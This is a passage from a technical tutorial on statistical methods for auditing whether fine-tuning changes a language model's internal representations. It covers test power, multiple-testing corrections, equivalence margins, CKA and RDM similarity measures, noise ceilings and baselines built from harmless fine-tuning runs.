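Both numbers assume that the auditor already has the ideal probe. Hai and Li's trained probes needed a fraction of informative inputs 2 to 2.5 times the predicted threshold. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that fraction, so trained probes need roughly four to six times as many inputs. Finding nothing on a hundred prompts is therefore very little evidence that a weak, diluted distinction is absent.

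For a change between checkpoints, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a two-sided test at the 5 percent level will detect 80 percent of the time. In the example with 50 prompts per class and a distance in the high thirties, the standard error was 2.5, so the audit could reliably detect only changes of about 7 or more. With 200 prompts per class, the standard error falls to 0.8 and the smallest detectable change to about 2.2. Quadrupling the number of prompts usually halves the standard error, but here it falls further because the noise-times-noise term shrinks with the square of the sample size.

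### Many layers, many concepts

An auditor who follows four concepts through 30 layers runs 120 tests. Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, about six would be significant at the 5 percent level, and a report that mentioned only those six would look alarming. In Hai and Li's noise data, 83 to 95 percent of sets of 24 tests produced at least one false positive without the 1.4 correction. With both the 1.4 correction and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by 24, at most 3 percent did.

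The Bonferroni correction also discards real findings, particularly when tests overlap. It kept 109 of the 162 detections that Hai and Li made on real models. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, kept 159.

Neighbouring layers of a language model have similar activations, so their test results are strongly correlated. The paired bootstrap can account for this. In each resample, the auditor measures how many standard errors the change at each layer is from its observed value, and records the largest deviation. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the threshold for every layer. If the layers' results are almost perfectly correlated, the threshold will be only slightly higher than for a single test.

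Testing one layer chosen in advance avoids the correction, but there is no standard layer to choose. Hai and Li scanned all layers of two small models using diluted data. The last layer was never the best, and the best was one of the first two in five of eight cases, probably because their signal depended on single words. The auditor could choose a layer using calibration prompts on the original checkpoint, but fine-tuning might change a different layer. Searching for the layer with the largest change and then reporting its result as if it were the only test is not legitimate.

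### Changed, equivalent or undetermined

The lack of a significant change does not show that fine-tuning left the representation intact. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that with a small enough evaluation, no difference is detectable. To support a claim of equivalence, an auditor has to state a margin in advance and show that the change is smaller than that margin. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a change below the negative margin and one to rule out a change above the positive margin. Both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies between the two margins.

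The verdict is *changed* if the 95 percent interval for the change in distance excludes zero, and *equivalent within the stated margin* if the 90 percent interval lies inside that margin. If neither holds, the verdict is *undetermined*.

The second verdict depends largely on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models on their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. An auditor who sees the data before choosing a margin can nearly always find one that makes the pairs equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* derived its margins from the data, so it treats them only as bounds on how large an effect could be. It calls one result inconclusive, even though the estimate was close to zero, because the bound was too wide to be useful.

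There is no accepted margin for changes in the distance between safety-relevant representations. For other measurements, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets its margin for probe scores at twice the tolerance it had measured between the best layers, and *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses about a fifth of the standard deviation of its scores. An auditor could derive a margin from the highest error rate that the developer can accept in a monitor. With Gaussian noise and a threshold halfway between the classes, an ideal monitor makes errors on 0.08 percent of prompts at a squared distance of 40 and on 0.2 percent at 33. If the squared distance starts at 40 and the developer can accept at most 0.2 percent, the margin is 7. The auditor could also base the margin on the spread between harmless retrainings, if there are enough checkpoints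 to measure it.

The table applies that margin to four possible audits, using the standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8 from before.

| Prompts per class | Distance before and after | 90% interval for the change | 95% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40, 30 | -11.3 to -8.7 | -11.6 to -8.4 | Changed |
| 200 | 40, 39 | -2.3 to 0.3 | -2.6 to 0.6 | Equivalent within 7 |
| 50 | 40, 36 | -8.1 to 0.1 | -8.9 to 0.9 | Undetermined |
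| 200 | 40, 37 | -4.3 to -1.7 | -4.6 to -1.4 | Changed, but equivalent within 7 |

As the last row shows, a change can be detectable and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) found this when it compared twelve models' scores on a set of puzzles in English and Korean. A paired test detected a difference between the languages for four of the models, but the difference was never more than 4.8 percentage points, and all twelve were equivalent within the margin of 10. With enough prompts, an auditor will detect some change after almost any fine-tuning, so in a large audit the margin matters more than the significance test.

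We can claim equivalence at all 30 layers only if every layer passes the test. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure prevents us from making it, but a claim that some layer has changed does need one.

The auditor with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts measured a distance of 4.0 before customer-service training and 3.3 afterwards. If these were crossnobis distances from the same 4,096-dimensional model, the change of -0.7 would have a standard error of about 2.3, so these tests could not establish whether the distance had changed. The 95 percent interval for the change would run from -5.2 to 3.8, which includes both a complete loss of the distinction and a near doubling of it. The auditor would need about 500 prompts per class to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 0.7.

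## Comparing the whole arrangement of conditions across models

Subtracting one checkpoint's activations from another's makes sense only if each unit has the same function in both. That is usually true after light fine-tuning, but not for two models that started from different random weights. In Li and Ni's image networks, same-numbered units were practically uncorrelated between networks that differed only in training seed. An auditor comparing separately trained models can either align their coordinates first or use a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates.

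### Lining up the coordinates

Li and Ni explain why the units end up in different places. Their network computes its outputs as Wh + c, where h is the last layer's activation, W is a matrix of weights and c is a constant. If Q is any rotation, replacing h with Qh and W with WQᵀ gives exactly the same outputs, so training doesn't favor one set of coordinates over another. In practice this freedom is only approximate, because the units in these networks can't go below zero and most rotations would make some of them negative.

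Orthogonal Procrustes alignment undoes such a rotation. Let A and B hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. The method finds the rotation or reflection R that makes AR as close as possible to B:

minimise ‖AR − B‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. If AᵀB = USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

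Li and Ni fitted a Procrustes alignment between their networks on half of the test images and measured the
correlation per unit on the other half. Alignment raised it from 0.003 to 0.813. The correlation stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they varied the share of images used for fitting from a quarter to three quarters. On a simpler set of images, alignment raised the correlation from 0.005 to 0.902. They tested only one small architecture, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

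Measuring on separate inputs is essential, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters. Some rotation will match even two unrelated sets of 100 random activations almost perfectly, with a similarity of about 0.99 out of 1, because random vectors in so many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles. The match would disappear on new inputs. Li and Ni had 5,000 images for 512 units, but an auditor with a few hundred handwritten prompts would have to fit the rotation on ordinary text, apply it to the prompts, and hope that the same rotation suits both.

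Alignment is worth this trouble when the question is about a particular direction, such as whether a probe trained on one model would work on another. For most other questions, distances are simpler because they need no fitting and work for models with different numbers of units.

### Three scores for two arrangements

Let d and m be the lists of distances from two RDMs, with the pairs of conditions in the same order. The most common scores are the correlation between d and m, their cosine, and linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which uses the activations directly. For CKA, A and B are again the activation matrices, but with each column's mean subtracted.

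| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RDM correlation | (d − mean of d) · (m − mean of m), divided by the lengths of both | Overall scale, and any constant added to every distance |
| RDM cosine similarity | d · m / (‖d‖ ‖m‖) | Overall scale |
| Linear CKA | ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖) | Overall scale |

With ordinary squared distances, all three also ignore rotations and shifts of the activation space.

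In the earlier example with three conditions, model A had squared distances of 4, 1 and 5, and a model that grouped alarming wording with harm had 4, 5 and 1. The correlation between the two RDMs is -0.85, the cosine similarity is 0.62 and the linear CKA is 0.37. The correlation is negative because it depends only on how the distances differ from their average, and the second and third distances fall on opposite sides of the average in the two models. The cosine is positive because both models separate all three conditions at least a little.

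None of the scores would detect a uniform weakening. If fine-tuning halved every distance, all three would equal 1. They also need at least three conditions to be useful. With only harmful and harmless requests, each model has a single distance, so the cosine is 1 whenever both distances are above zero. These scores therefore can't replace a test of whether a particular distance has changed.

The choice between correlation and cosine depends on how the auditor estimated the distances. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) point out that the correlation removes noise inflation only if the noise inflates every distance by the same amount. They simulated four conditions and two candidate arrangements. The first grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the second grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with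 4. The data were pure noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring conditions. With plug-in distances, the RDM correlation favoured the first arrangement about 77 percent of the time. With crossvalidated distances, the cosine favoured each arrangement half the time, as it should with pure noise.

An audit with matched prompts could have the same problem. If the harmful and harmless prompts share topics but the alarmingly worded ones don't, the errors in the harmful and harmless averages are correlated. Plug-in distances would then understate how far apart harmful and harmless requests are, relative to the other pairs.

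In the same simulations, when the errors were independent, correlating plug-in distances identified the true arrangement more often than the crossvalidated comparison did, although the difference shrank as the number of data parts grew. But a correlation ignores the zero point of the distances. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within categories and 2 between them in one model, and 1 and 10 in another. The correlation between the two RDMs is 1, although the second model separates the categories far more clearly.

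### Distances that share an error

Both scores treat every distance as a separate piece of evidence, but estimated distances that share a condition tend to be wrong in the same direction. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that the errors in two such distances have a correlation of 0.25, assuming independent noise and no true differences between conditions. Distances with no condition in common have uncorrelated errors.

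Even a correlation of 0.25 has a large effect when there are many distances. With 40 conditions there are 780 distances, and random errors tend to push them all up or down together. The variance along that shared direction is 40 times the variance along most of the others. An ordinary cosine gives the noisy average distance the same weight as the more precisely measured contrasts between pairs.

The solution is to whiten the distances, which is a separate step from whitening the activations. Let V be the matrix of covariances between the errors of the distances, calculated as if all the true distances were zero. The whitened cosine similarity is

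dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d × mᵀV⁻¹m).

When the distances are crossvalidated, Diedrichsen and colleagues call this measure the whitened unbiased RDM cosine similarity, or WUC. They tested it in simulations based on three brain-scanning experiments with 5, 31 and 92 conditions. With it, they identified the correct model nearly as often as with a likelihood-ratio test, the best possible method when signal and noise are Gaussian, as they were here. Its advantage over the ordinary cosine grew with the number of conditions.

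For the two three-condition models, V has 1 on the diagonal and 0.25 everywhere else, and the whitened cosine is 0.37, the same as the CKA. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that these two measures are always equal when the distances are plug-in squared distances and the noise is independent and equally large for all conditions. Linear CKA is therefore a form of RSA that handles the correlated errors well but does not remove the inflation caused by noise.

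A cosine, whitened or not, needs a baseline because it can be high simply because both models separate most of the conditions. Diedrichsen and colleagues note that comparing every model with a flat RDM, in which all conditions are equally far apart, is often useful. For the three conditions here, Model A's whitened cosine with the flat RDM is 0.81, and its ordinary cosine is 0.89. If two language models score 0.85 with each other and 0.81 with the flat RDM, they share little beyond separating the conditions.

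### Too few inputs, or too few units

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so the RDMs of two unrelated sets of random vectors are both nearly flat, and two flat RDMs match. This makes ordinary CKA misleading when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of random activations, with n inputs and d dimensions that vary independently and equally, its expected value is roughly

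d / (d + n).

With 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.98. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the figure, but an auditor can't assume it is near zero.

The usual correction dates from 2012, when Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimate of the numerator, and Murphy and colleagues applied it to comparisons between brains and networks in 2024. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the formula. Let K and L be the two models' tables of dot products between inputs, with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be a column of ones. Then

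H(K, L) = [tr(KL) − 2 × 1ᵀKL1/(n − 2) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)),

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)).

Zeroing the diagonal removes each input's similarity to itself, much as a crossnobis distance leaves out the product of a topic's error with itself. The other terms correct for estimating the averages from the same inputs. The numerator averages zero for unrelated data, so the score can be negative.

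Sampling only some of the units causes an error in the opposite direction, which this correction leaves in place. Chun and colleagues show that the debiased score is then too low by a factor of approximately

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of sampled units and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the full activations vary. If both models have 300 such dimensions and the researcher samples 200 units from each, a perfect match scores only about 0.40.

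*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) traces the loss to the principal axes of the data. The strongest axes survive the sampling, but the weaker ones blend into each other, differently in each sample. This is a serious problem for neuroscientists, who record a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain region. An auditor with full access to a model can avoid it by reading every unit. But the problem returns if the auditor saves disk space by keeping only a few hundred random units or a random projection of the activations.

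### Finding the chance level by shuffling

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested how much these biases had affected a well-known result. In 2024, Huh and colleagues had proposed that neural networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even between image models and text models. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with model size. But larger models also have more dimensions, which raises CKA, and more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers gives more chances of a high score by luck.

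Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and their accompanying texts, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They corrected each score as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity between the two models with each picture matched to its own text.
2. Shuffle the texts so that each picture has a random partner, and recalculate. Repeat this many times (200 in their simulations).
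3. Sort all the scores, including the original one, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
4. Calculate the calibrated score, (original − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace it with zero if it is negative.

With a threshold of 0.90, a raw score of 0.93 becomes 0.30. A perfect score stays at 1, and scores that shuffled data would commonly produce become 0.

If the reported score is the best match over all layers, step 2 has to repeat that search for each shuffle. Each shuffle applies the same random order to every layer of one model, and the best match in the shuffled data goes into the list. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because in simulations with unrelated data this still gave higher scores to deeper models.

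After the correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes alignment, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But scores based on nearest neighbours stayed strongly correlated with capability. One of them measures how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the models are. As capability increased, the models agreed more on which inputs were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since agreement on all distances would imply agreement on neighbours but not the reverse.

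*From Layers to Networks* (2026) combines the similarity structure of several layers into one matrix per network and compares these matrices, which avoids the search for a best layer.

The shuffling test is of limited use in a safety audit because it can only rule out that two models have nothing in common. Two checkpoints of the same model would nearly always pass, even if fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, because they would still represent topic, language and length similarly. The test is better suited to comparing separately trained models, particularly ones that differ in width or depth.

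The shuffling method also matters. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails for grouped inputs unless the shuffle respects the groups. In an audit with several versions of each topic, the auditor would have to move whole topics together. But that pairs harmful prompts with other harmful prompts, so it tests whether the models agree about topics, not harm. To test agreement on the arrangement of conditions, the auditor can instead shuffle the condition labels of one RDM. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Four conditions lower that limit to 1/24, or about 0.04, but in practice an auditor would want more than four.

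### New conditions and new training runs

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model 20 times from different seeds and measures an RDM for each run. The auditor compares these RDMs with two candidate arrangements. One places alarmingly worded requests close to harmless ones, as in the original model, and the other places them close to harmful ones. If the runs match the first better on average, would that also be true of new runs and new kinds of request?

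Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare models across people instead of training runs. They usually calculate each model's fit to each person's RDM and run a t-test across people. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* shows that this can produce many false positives if the claim is also about new conditions. In its simulation, two models fitted equally well over a pool of 1,000 conditions, and each experiment used a small sample of them. Tests that treated only the people as a random sample had false positive rates that rose with the number of people, reaching 60 percent with 40 people. Adding people made the result more precise for the sampled conditions, but the tests did not account for how much the result would change with a different sample of conditions. Extra training seeds would mislead an auditor in the same way.

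The remedy is to resample both people and conditions with replacement. When a condition appears twice in a resample, the analysis leaves out its distance to itself, because this is zero in every RDM and would make every model look better. But simply resampling both at once overestimates the uncertainty. If the true variance of the result is

variance from people + variance from conditions + variance from noise,

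then resampling only people gives the first and third terms, and resampling only conditions gives the second and third. Resampling both counts the noise three times. The corrected estimate is

2 × (people-only variance + conditions-only variance) − variance from resampling both.

Suppose people contribute 1, conditions 4 and noise 2, so the true variance is 7. The three bootstraps give 3, 6 and 11, and the correction gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. The method keeps the estimate between the larger single-factor variance and the uncorrected variance to prevent chance errors from producing an absurd result.

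In simulations that used the layers of an image network as the true models, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 conditions. A wrong layer significantly beat the true one in only 0.3 percent of cases. The correction also worked on recordings from mice with at least about 40 pictures. With fewer conditions, the bootstrap over conditions overestimated the uncertainty, which is safer than underestimating it.

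An auditor can apply the method by using training runs in place of people, provided that every run processes the same conditions. No published study appears to have tested this on language models. Few audits will have the required 20 fine-tuning runs, and three broad conditions are far short of the 40 needed. Splitting "harmful requests" into dozens of specific kinds would help supply more conditions. In the image-network simulations, conditions varied more than people did, so adding conditions improved the tests more than adding people. Fine-tuning runs could vary more than conditions, in which case adding runs would help more.

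Not every audit needs to generalize to new conditions. The same paper gives the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers, so there were no others to generalize to. Similarly, if a policy lists six kinds of forbidden request and the audit covers all six, the auditor can keep the conditions fixed and resample runs and prompts within each condition.

### What crossnobis RDMs add to debiased CKA

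Debiased CKA is much easier to use than a crossnobis RDM because it needs only one activation per prompt. To calculate a crossnobis RDM, the auditor also has to define the conditions, collect several independent prompts for each, and estimate the noise covariance from how the activations vary within conditions.

One benefit of this extra work is that the auditor decides what counts as noise. When CKA compares individual prompts, it treats every difference between them as part of the representation, including differences in topic unrelated to safety. Suppose one unit has a value of 1 for harmful prompts and -1 for harmless prompts, in equal numbers, while topic varies independently on 19 other units with a variance of 1 each. If fine-tuning sets the first unit to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, but with enough prompts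 the CKA between the two checkpoints would still be √(19/20), or about 0.97. The squared distance between the harmful and harmless averages would fall from 4 to 0.

An RDM also shows which conditions have moved, because it has a separate entry for each pair. A CKA of 0.97, by contrast, could mean that one important distinction has vanished or that all of them have shifted a little. The auditor can test the RDM entries individually, correcting for the number of tests.

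Crossnobis distances also have a fixed zero and a common unit. If each model's distances are in units of its own noise, squared distances of 16 in one model and 4 in another mean that the first model separates the two conditions twice as far, relative to the scatter among prompts. CKA and the whitened cosine both discard this information because they ignore overall scale. An auditor who reduces two crossnobis RDMs to a single score should therefore report the distances as well.

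Debiased CKA with a shuffling test is the sensible choice for comparing two unrelated models on a large collection of unlabelled text, because crossvalidated distances require replicates, which such text lacks. For a named safety distinction, a high CKA is weak evidence that the distinction has survived, so it is worth collecting the extra prompts needed to compute crossvalidated distances.

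## Setting a noise ceiling and reading scores against it

A correlation of 0.90 between the RDMs of two checkpoints may mean that fine-tuning rearranged the conditions, or that it changed nothing and the auditor used too few prompts for even a perfect match to score 1. A noise ceiling estimates the score that a perfect match would get with the data available.

### Two bounds on the best possible score

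Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out a procedure that many neuroscientists have followed since. Each person in a study has an RDM, and a candidate's score is its average correlation with those RDMs. The ceiling consists of two bounds:

1. Standardize each person's RDM by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that everyone counts equally.
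2. For the upper bound, average all the RDMs, correlate the result with each person's RDM, and average the correlations.
3. For the lower bound, correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's, and average these correlations.

No candidate can score above the upper bound on the data used to compute it. Let uᵢ be person i's RDM, standardized and scaled to length 1, and let c be a candidate RDM standardized and scaled in the same way. The candidate's average correlation with the people's RDMs is c · ū, where ū is the average of all the uᵢ. This is largest when c points in the same direction as ū, so the best candidate is the average RDM.

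The upper bound overestimates how well the true RDM, the one everyone would have without noise, would match each person's RDM. Each person's RDM is compared with an average that includes it, so part of the agreement comes from that RDM's own noise. The lower bound removes this agreement by leaving the person out of the average. The average of the others is still noisy, though, so it matches the left-out person's RDM less well than the true RDM would, which makes the lower bound too low on average.

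If every two people's RDMs have the same correlation r, then

upper bound = √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n),

lower bound = r√(n − 1) / √(1 + (n − 2)r),

where n is the number of people. The true RDM scores √r. For r = 0.5 this is 0.71, and the bounds close in on it slowly:

| Number of RDMs | Lower bound, r = 0.5 | Upper bound, r = 0.5 | Upper bound, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
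| 4 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

With pure noise, the lower bound is zero on average, but the upper bound is 1/√n. An auditor who had four fine-tuning runs and looked only at the upper bound could see a ceiling of 0.50 even if the data contained only noise. Tan and Deng (2026) used the lower bound for this reason in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*. They compared 17 descriptions of street scenes, most of them from vision models, with scalp recordings from 61 people. The best vision model reached 51 percent of the lower bound.

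According to Nili and colleagues, researchers should look for a better candidate if the best one falls short of the ceiling. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they need better data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that researchers cannot reject a model whose score is not significantly below the ceiling. Even quite a poor model can avoid rejection when the data are noisy.

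A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee that the measurements are right. Tan and Deng's volunteers all saw the scenes in the same two blocks. Any response common to a whole block would increase the measured dissimilarity between scenes from different blocks for every volunteer, regardless of which streets they showed. Before Tan and Deng corrected for this, an RDM that contained only the division into blocks scored 0.22, or 78 percent of the lower bound. After the correction, it scored -0.01.

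### Splitting the prompts

Two checkpoints are not a group of people, but an auditor can still measure how repeatable each RDM is by calculating it separately from each half of the topics. The correlation between the two results is the split-half reliability. It understates the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only half the prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

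full reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

A split-half reliability of 0.60 implies a reliability of 0.75 for the full dataset. In each half, 60 percent of the variance is signal and 40 percent is noise. Doubling the data halves the noise variance from 40 to 20 and leaves the signal at 60, so signal makes up 60/80 of the total. With K times as much data, the reliability is Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r), where r is the original reliability. Here K is 2 and r is 0.60, which gives 1.2/1.6, or 0.75.

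For crossnobis distances, the corrected figure may still be too low. Part of their error comes from noise multiplied by noise, and doubling the number of prompts cuts the variance of that part to a quarter. If this were the only error, 0.60 would be corrected to 60/70, or 0.86.

Even without any further correction, a reliability estimate can help rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how much irrelevant context changes eight language models' accuracy on each question of a benchmark. The models showed little agreement on which questions were affected. On MMLU-Pro, the lowest split-half reliability was 0.60, so every model's full reliability was at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, so noise could not explain correlations near zero. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026)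 makes a similar argument about six metrics of novelty and diversity in generated text. Their reliabilities over prompts were at least 0.984, so noise can hardly explain why the metrics agree only moderately.

The highest correlation a candidate can be expected to reach with a noisy RDM is the square root of that RDM's reliability. If two RDMs each have a reliability of 0.75 and the same true arrangement, they correlate at 0.75 on average, but a noise-free candidate with that arrangement would correlate with either of them at √0.75, or 0.87. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite earlier work showing that researchers often miss this square root, which can inflate a model's score relative to the ceiling. They analyze models that predict each recording site's response, and find that common estimators set the ceiling too low in various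 settings. One cause is that some replicates, such as different people, have real differences that an estimator can count as noise. The same error could occur when the replicates are fine-tuning runs.

### Splitting the units measures something else

An auditor with only one activation per prompt might be tempted to split the model's units in half instead. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) does this to define feature-split stability. The method randomly splits the units into two groups, calculates an RDM from each, correlates the two RDMs, and averages the correlations over 30 random splits.

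As Raju explains, this is not a noise ceiling, because both groups of units respond to the same inputs. An unrepresentative batch of prompts would distort both RDMs in the same way, so they could agree perfectly even if a new batch gave a different arrangement.

The result also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the conditions vary along two independent directions. If every unit carries a mixture of both, either half of the units can be enough to recover the whole arrangement. After a rotation that puts each direction on its own unit, a split may leave one direction in each half, and the two RDMs then differ. When Raju rotated one set of activations onto its principal axes, its stability fell from 0.903 to nearly zero. Linear CKA between the original and rotated activations stayed at 1 because the rotation preserved all distances.

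Feature-split stability has a different use, which is to judge whether a probe that reads only some units depends on which units it reads. Raju tested 170 vision models and found that higher stability went with less variable probes on five of six datasets, after controlling for how well each model's features suited the task.

### What a similarity of 0.90 could mean

Suppose an audit covers 40 specific kinds of request, and the RDMs from before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.90. If the claim is only about the prompts in the audit, the ceiling is practically 1 because reruns barely differ, so a score of 0.90 means the arrangement of those prompts has changed. But if the claim is about the kinds of request that the prompts represent, the auditor needs a ceiling that accounts for the choice of prompts.

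Splitting the topics into halves A and B gives four RDMs, two for each checkpoint. The correlation between the two "before" RDMs is the reliability of the original checkpoint, r₀, and the correlation between the two "after" RDMs is the reliability of the fine-tuned one, r₁. If fine-tuning has changed nothing in the true arrangement, the correlation between checkpoints should be about

√(r₀ × r₁).

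To match this ceiling, the auditor has to correlate the "before" checkpoint from half A with the "after" checkpoint from half B, do the same the other way round, and average the two. All the correlations then come from half the prompts, so the auditor doesn't need to apply the Spearman–Brown formula to any of them.

Errors shared by both checkpoints cancel in the paired test of a single distance, but they inflate a correlation between RDMs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured this effect while comparing how 14 small language models arrange the directions that separate true from false statements about different kinds of fact. For the two most reliable models, using the same sample of sentences on both sides raised the agreement by 0.035 (standard error 0.016). The inflation could be larger in an audit, because two checkpoints of one model respond to individual prompts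 much more similarly than two unrelated models do.

If the reliabilities are 0.92 and 0.90, the ceiling is 0.91, so a similarity of 0.90 is practically the best possible. The auditor has found no sign of a change, although there could still be a small one. If the reliabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the ceiling is 0.985, and most of the gap between the same similarity of 0.90 and a perfect 1 has to come from the model.

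### How much harmless training changes

Almost any further training moves a model's activations, so a real change may be harmless. To judge its size, the auditor needs a benign-change baseline, which is a set of checkpoints fine-tuned from the same starting model in ways that should not affect safety. The auditor compares each of these with the original in the same way as the suspect checkpoint.

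| Ceiling from splitting prompts | Similarity of harmless fine-tunes to the original | What a similarity of 0.90 indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.91 | No change that the audit could detect |
| 0.985 | 0.87 to 0.94 | A real change, within the range that harmless training produces |
| 0.985 | 0.96 to 0.98 | A real change, larger than any harmless run produced |

The harmless runs should match the suspect run in everything that affects how far the weights move, such as the number of training steps and the learning rate. If the harmless runs had only a hundred steps at a low learning rate, any longer run would look suspicious, even if it were harmless too.

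The auditor also has to choose what varies between the runs. Repeating the customer-service training with new seeds shows how much its results vary. But if the customer-service data damage the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, every repeat will show the damage and the suspect checkpoint will look normal. To test whether the data caused damage, the auditor needs a baseline trained on other data.

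Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model less safe. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for danger, on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2 to 17.1 percent. A baseline that included such runs would make real damage look normal. The auditor should therefore test each baseline run's behaviour and discard the runs that became less safe. Discarding runs because their activations moved a lot would be circular, since that selection would itself narrow the baseline.

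The number of baseline runs limits how strong the evidence can be. If the suspect checkpoint were another harmless run, the chance that it would be the least similar would be 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of baseline runs. With five runs that chance is 1 in 6, so ranking as least similar is weak evidence that the checkpoint is unusual. Lowering the chance to 5 percent takes 19 runs.

Published results can't replace these runs, because the spread between seeds varies so much between studies. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a language model, and the resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), the CKA between networks trained on the same task with different seeds sometimes varied considerably, though less when the networks learned several tasks at once. The two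 results also aren't directly comparable, because two models can have the same pattern of similarity between layers without representing the inputs in the same way.

The spread between the last few checkpoints of a single run may be a usable substitute for the spread across full reruns, and it takes less compute to measure. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this for benchmark scores by training ten models with different starting weights and data orders. Across benchmarks, the spread of the final checkpoints predicted the noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). Benchmarks with noisier final checkpoints therefore tended to be noisier across seeds, but the two kinds of noise can still differ in size. An auditor would need at least a few full reruns to find the right scale. Nobody appears to have tested the substitute on distances between representations.

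The baseline should cover the distance that matters for safety as well as overall similarity. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that ordinary training moved a model's representations further than did a stress test that restored its harmful capabilities. A checkpoint could therefore be well within the normal range for overall movement and still have lost an important distinction. Similarly, in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning left the overall arrangement of the raw activations largely intact but substantially changed which features a sparse autoencoder found in them.

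### Dividing by the ceiling

Since noise lowers correlations, it is natural to try to undo the damage. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

An observed correlation of 0.55 with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.55/√(0.75 × 0.60), or 0.82. The reliabilities have to describe the same amount of data as the correlation. Using split-half reliabilities to correct a correlation from the full data makes the result too high.

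The formula can give impossible values when the reliabilities are low. A correlation of 0.18 with reliabilities of 0.10 and 0.20 becomes 0.18/0.14, or about 1.27, but a correlation can't exceed 1. With reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, the result would be 0.73. Reliability estimates from a small sample can easily be off by 0.10.

Li and Ni found the problem in real data. They compared two measures of how hard a training image is for a network: the size of the network's error early in training, and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. They averaged each measure over two training seeds, then correlated the two within each of 100 image classes, using about 500 images per class. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near or below zero.

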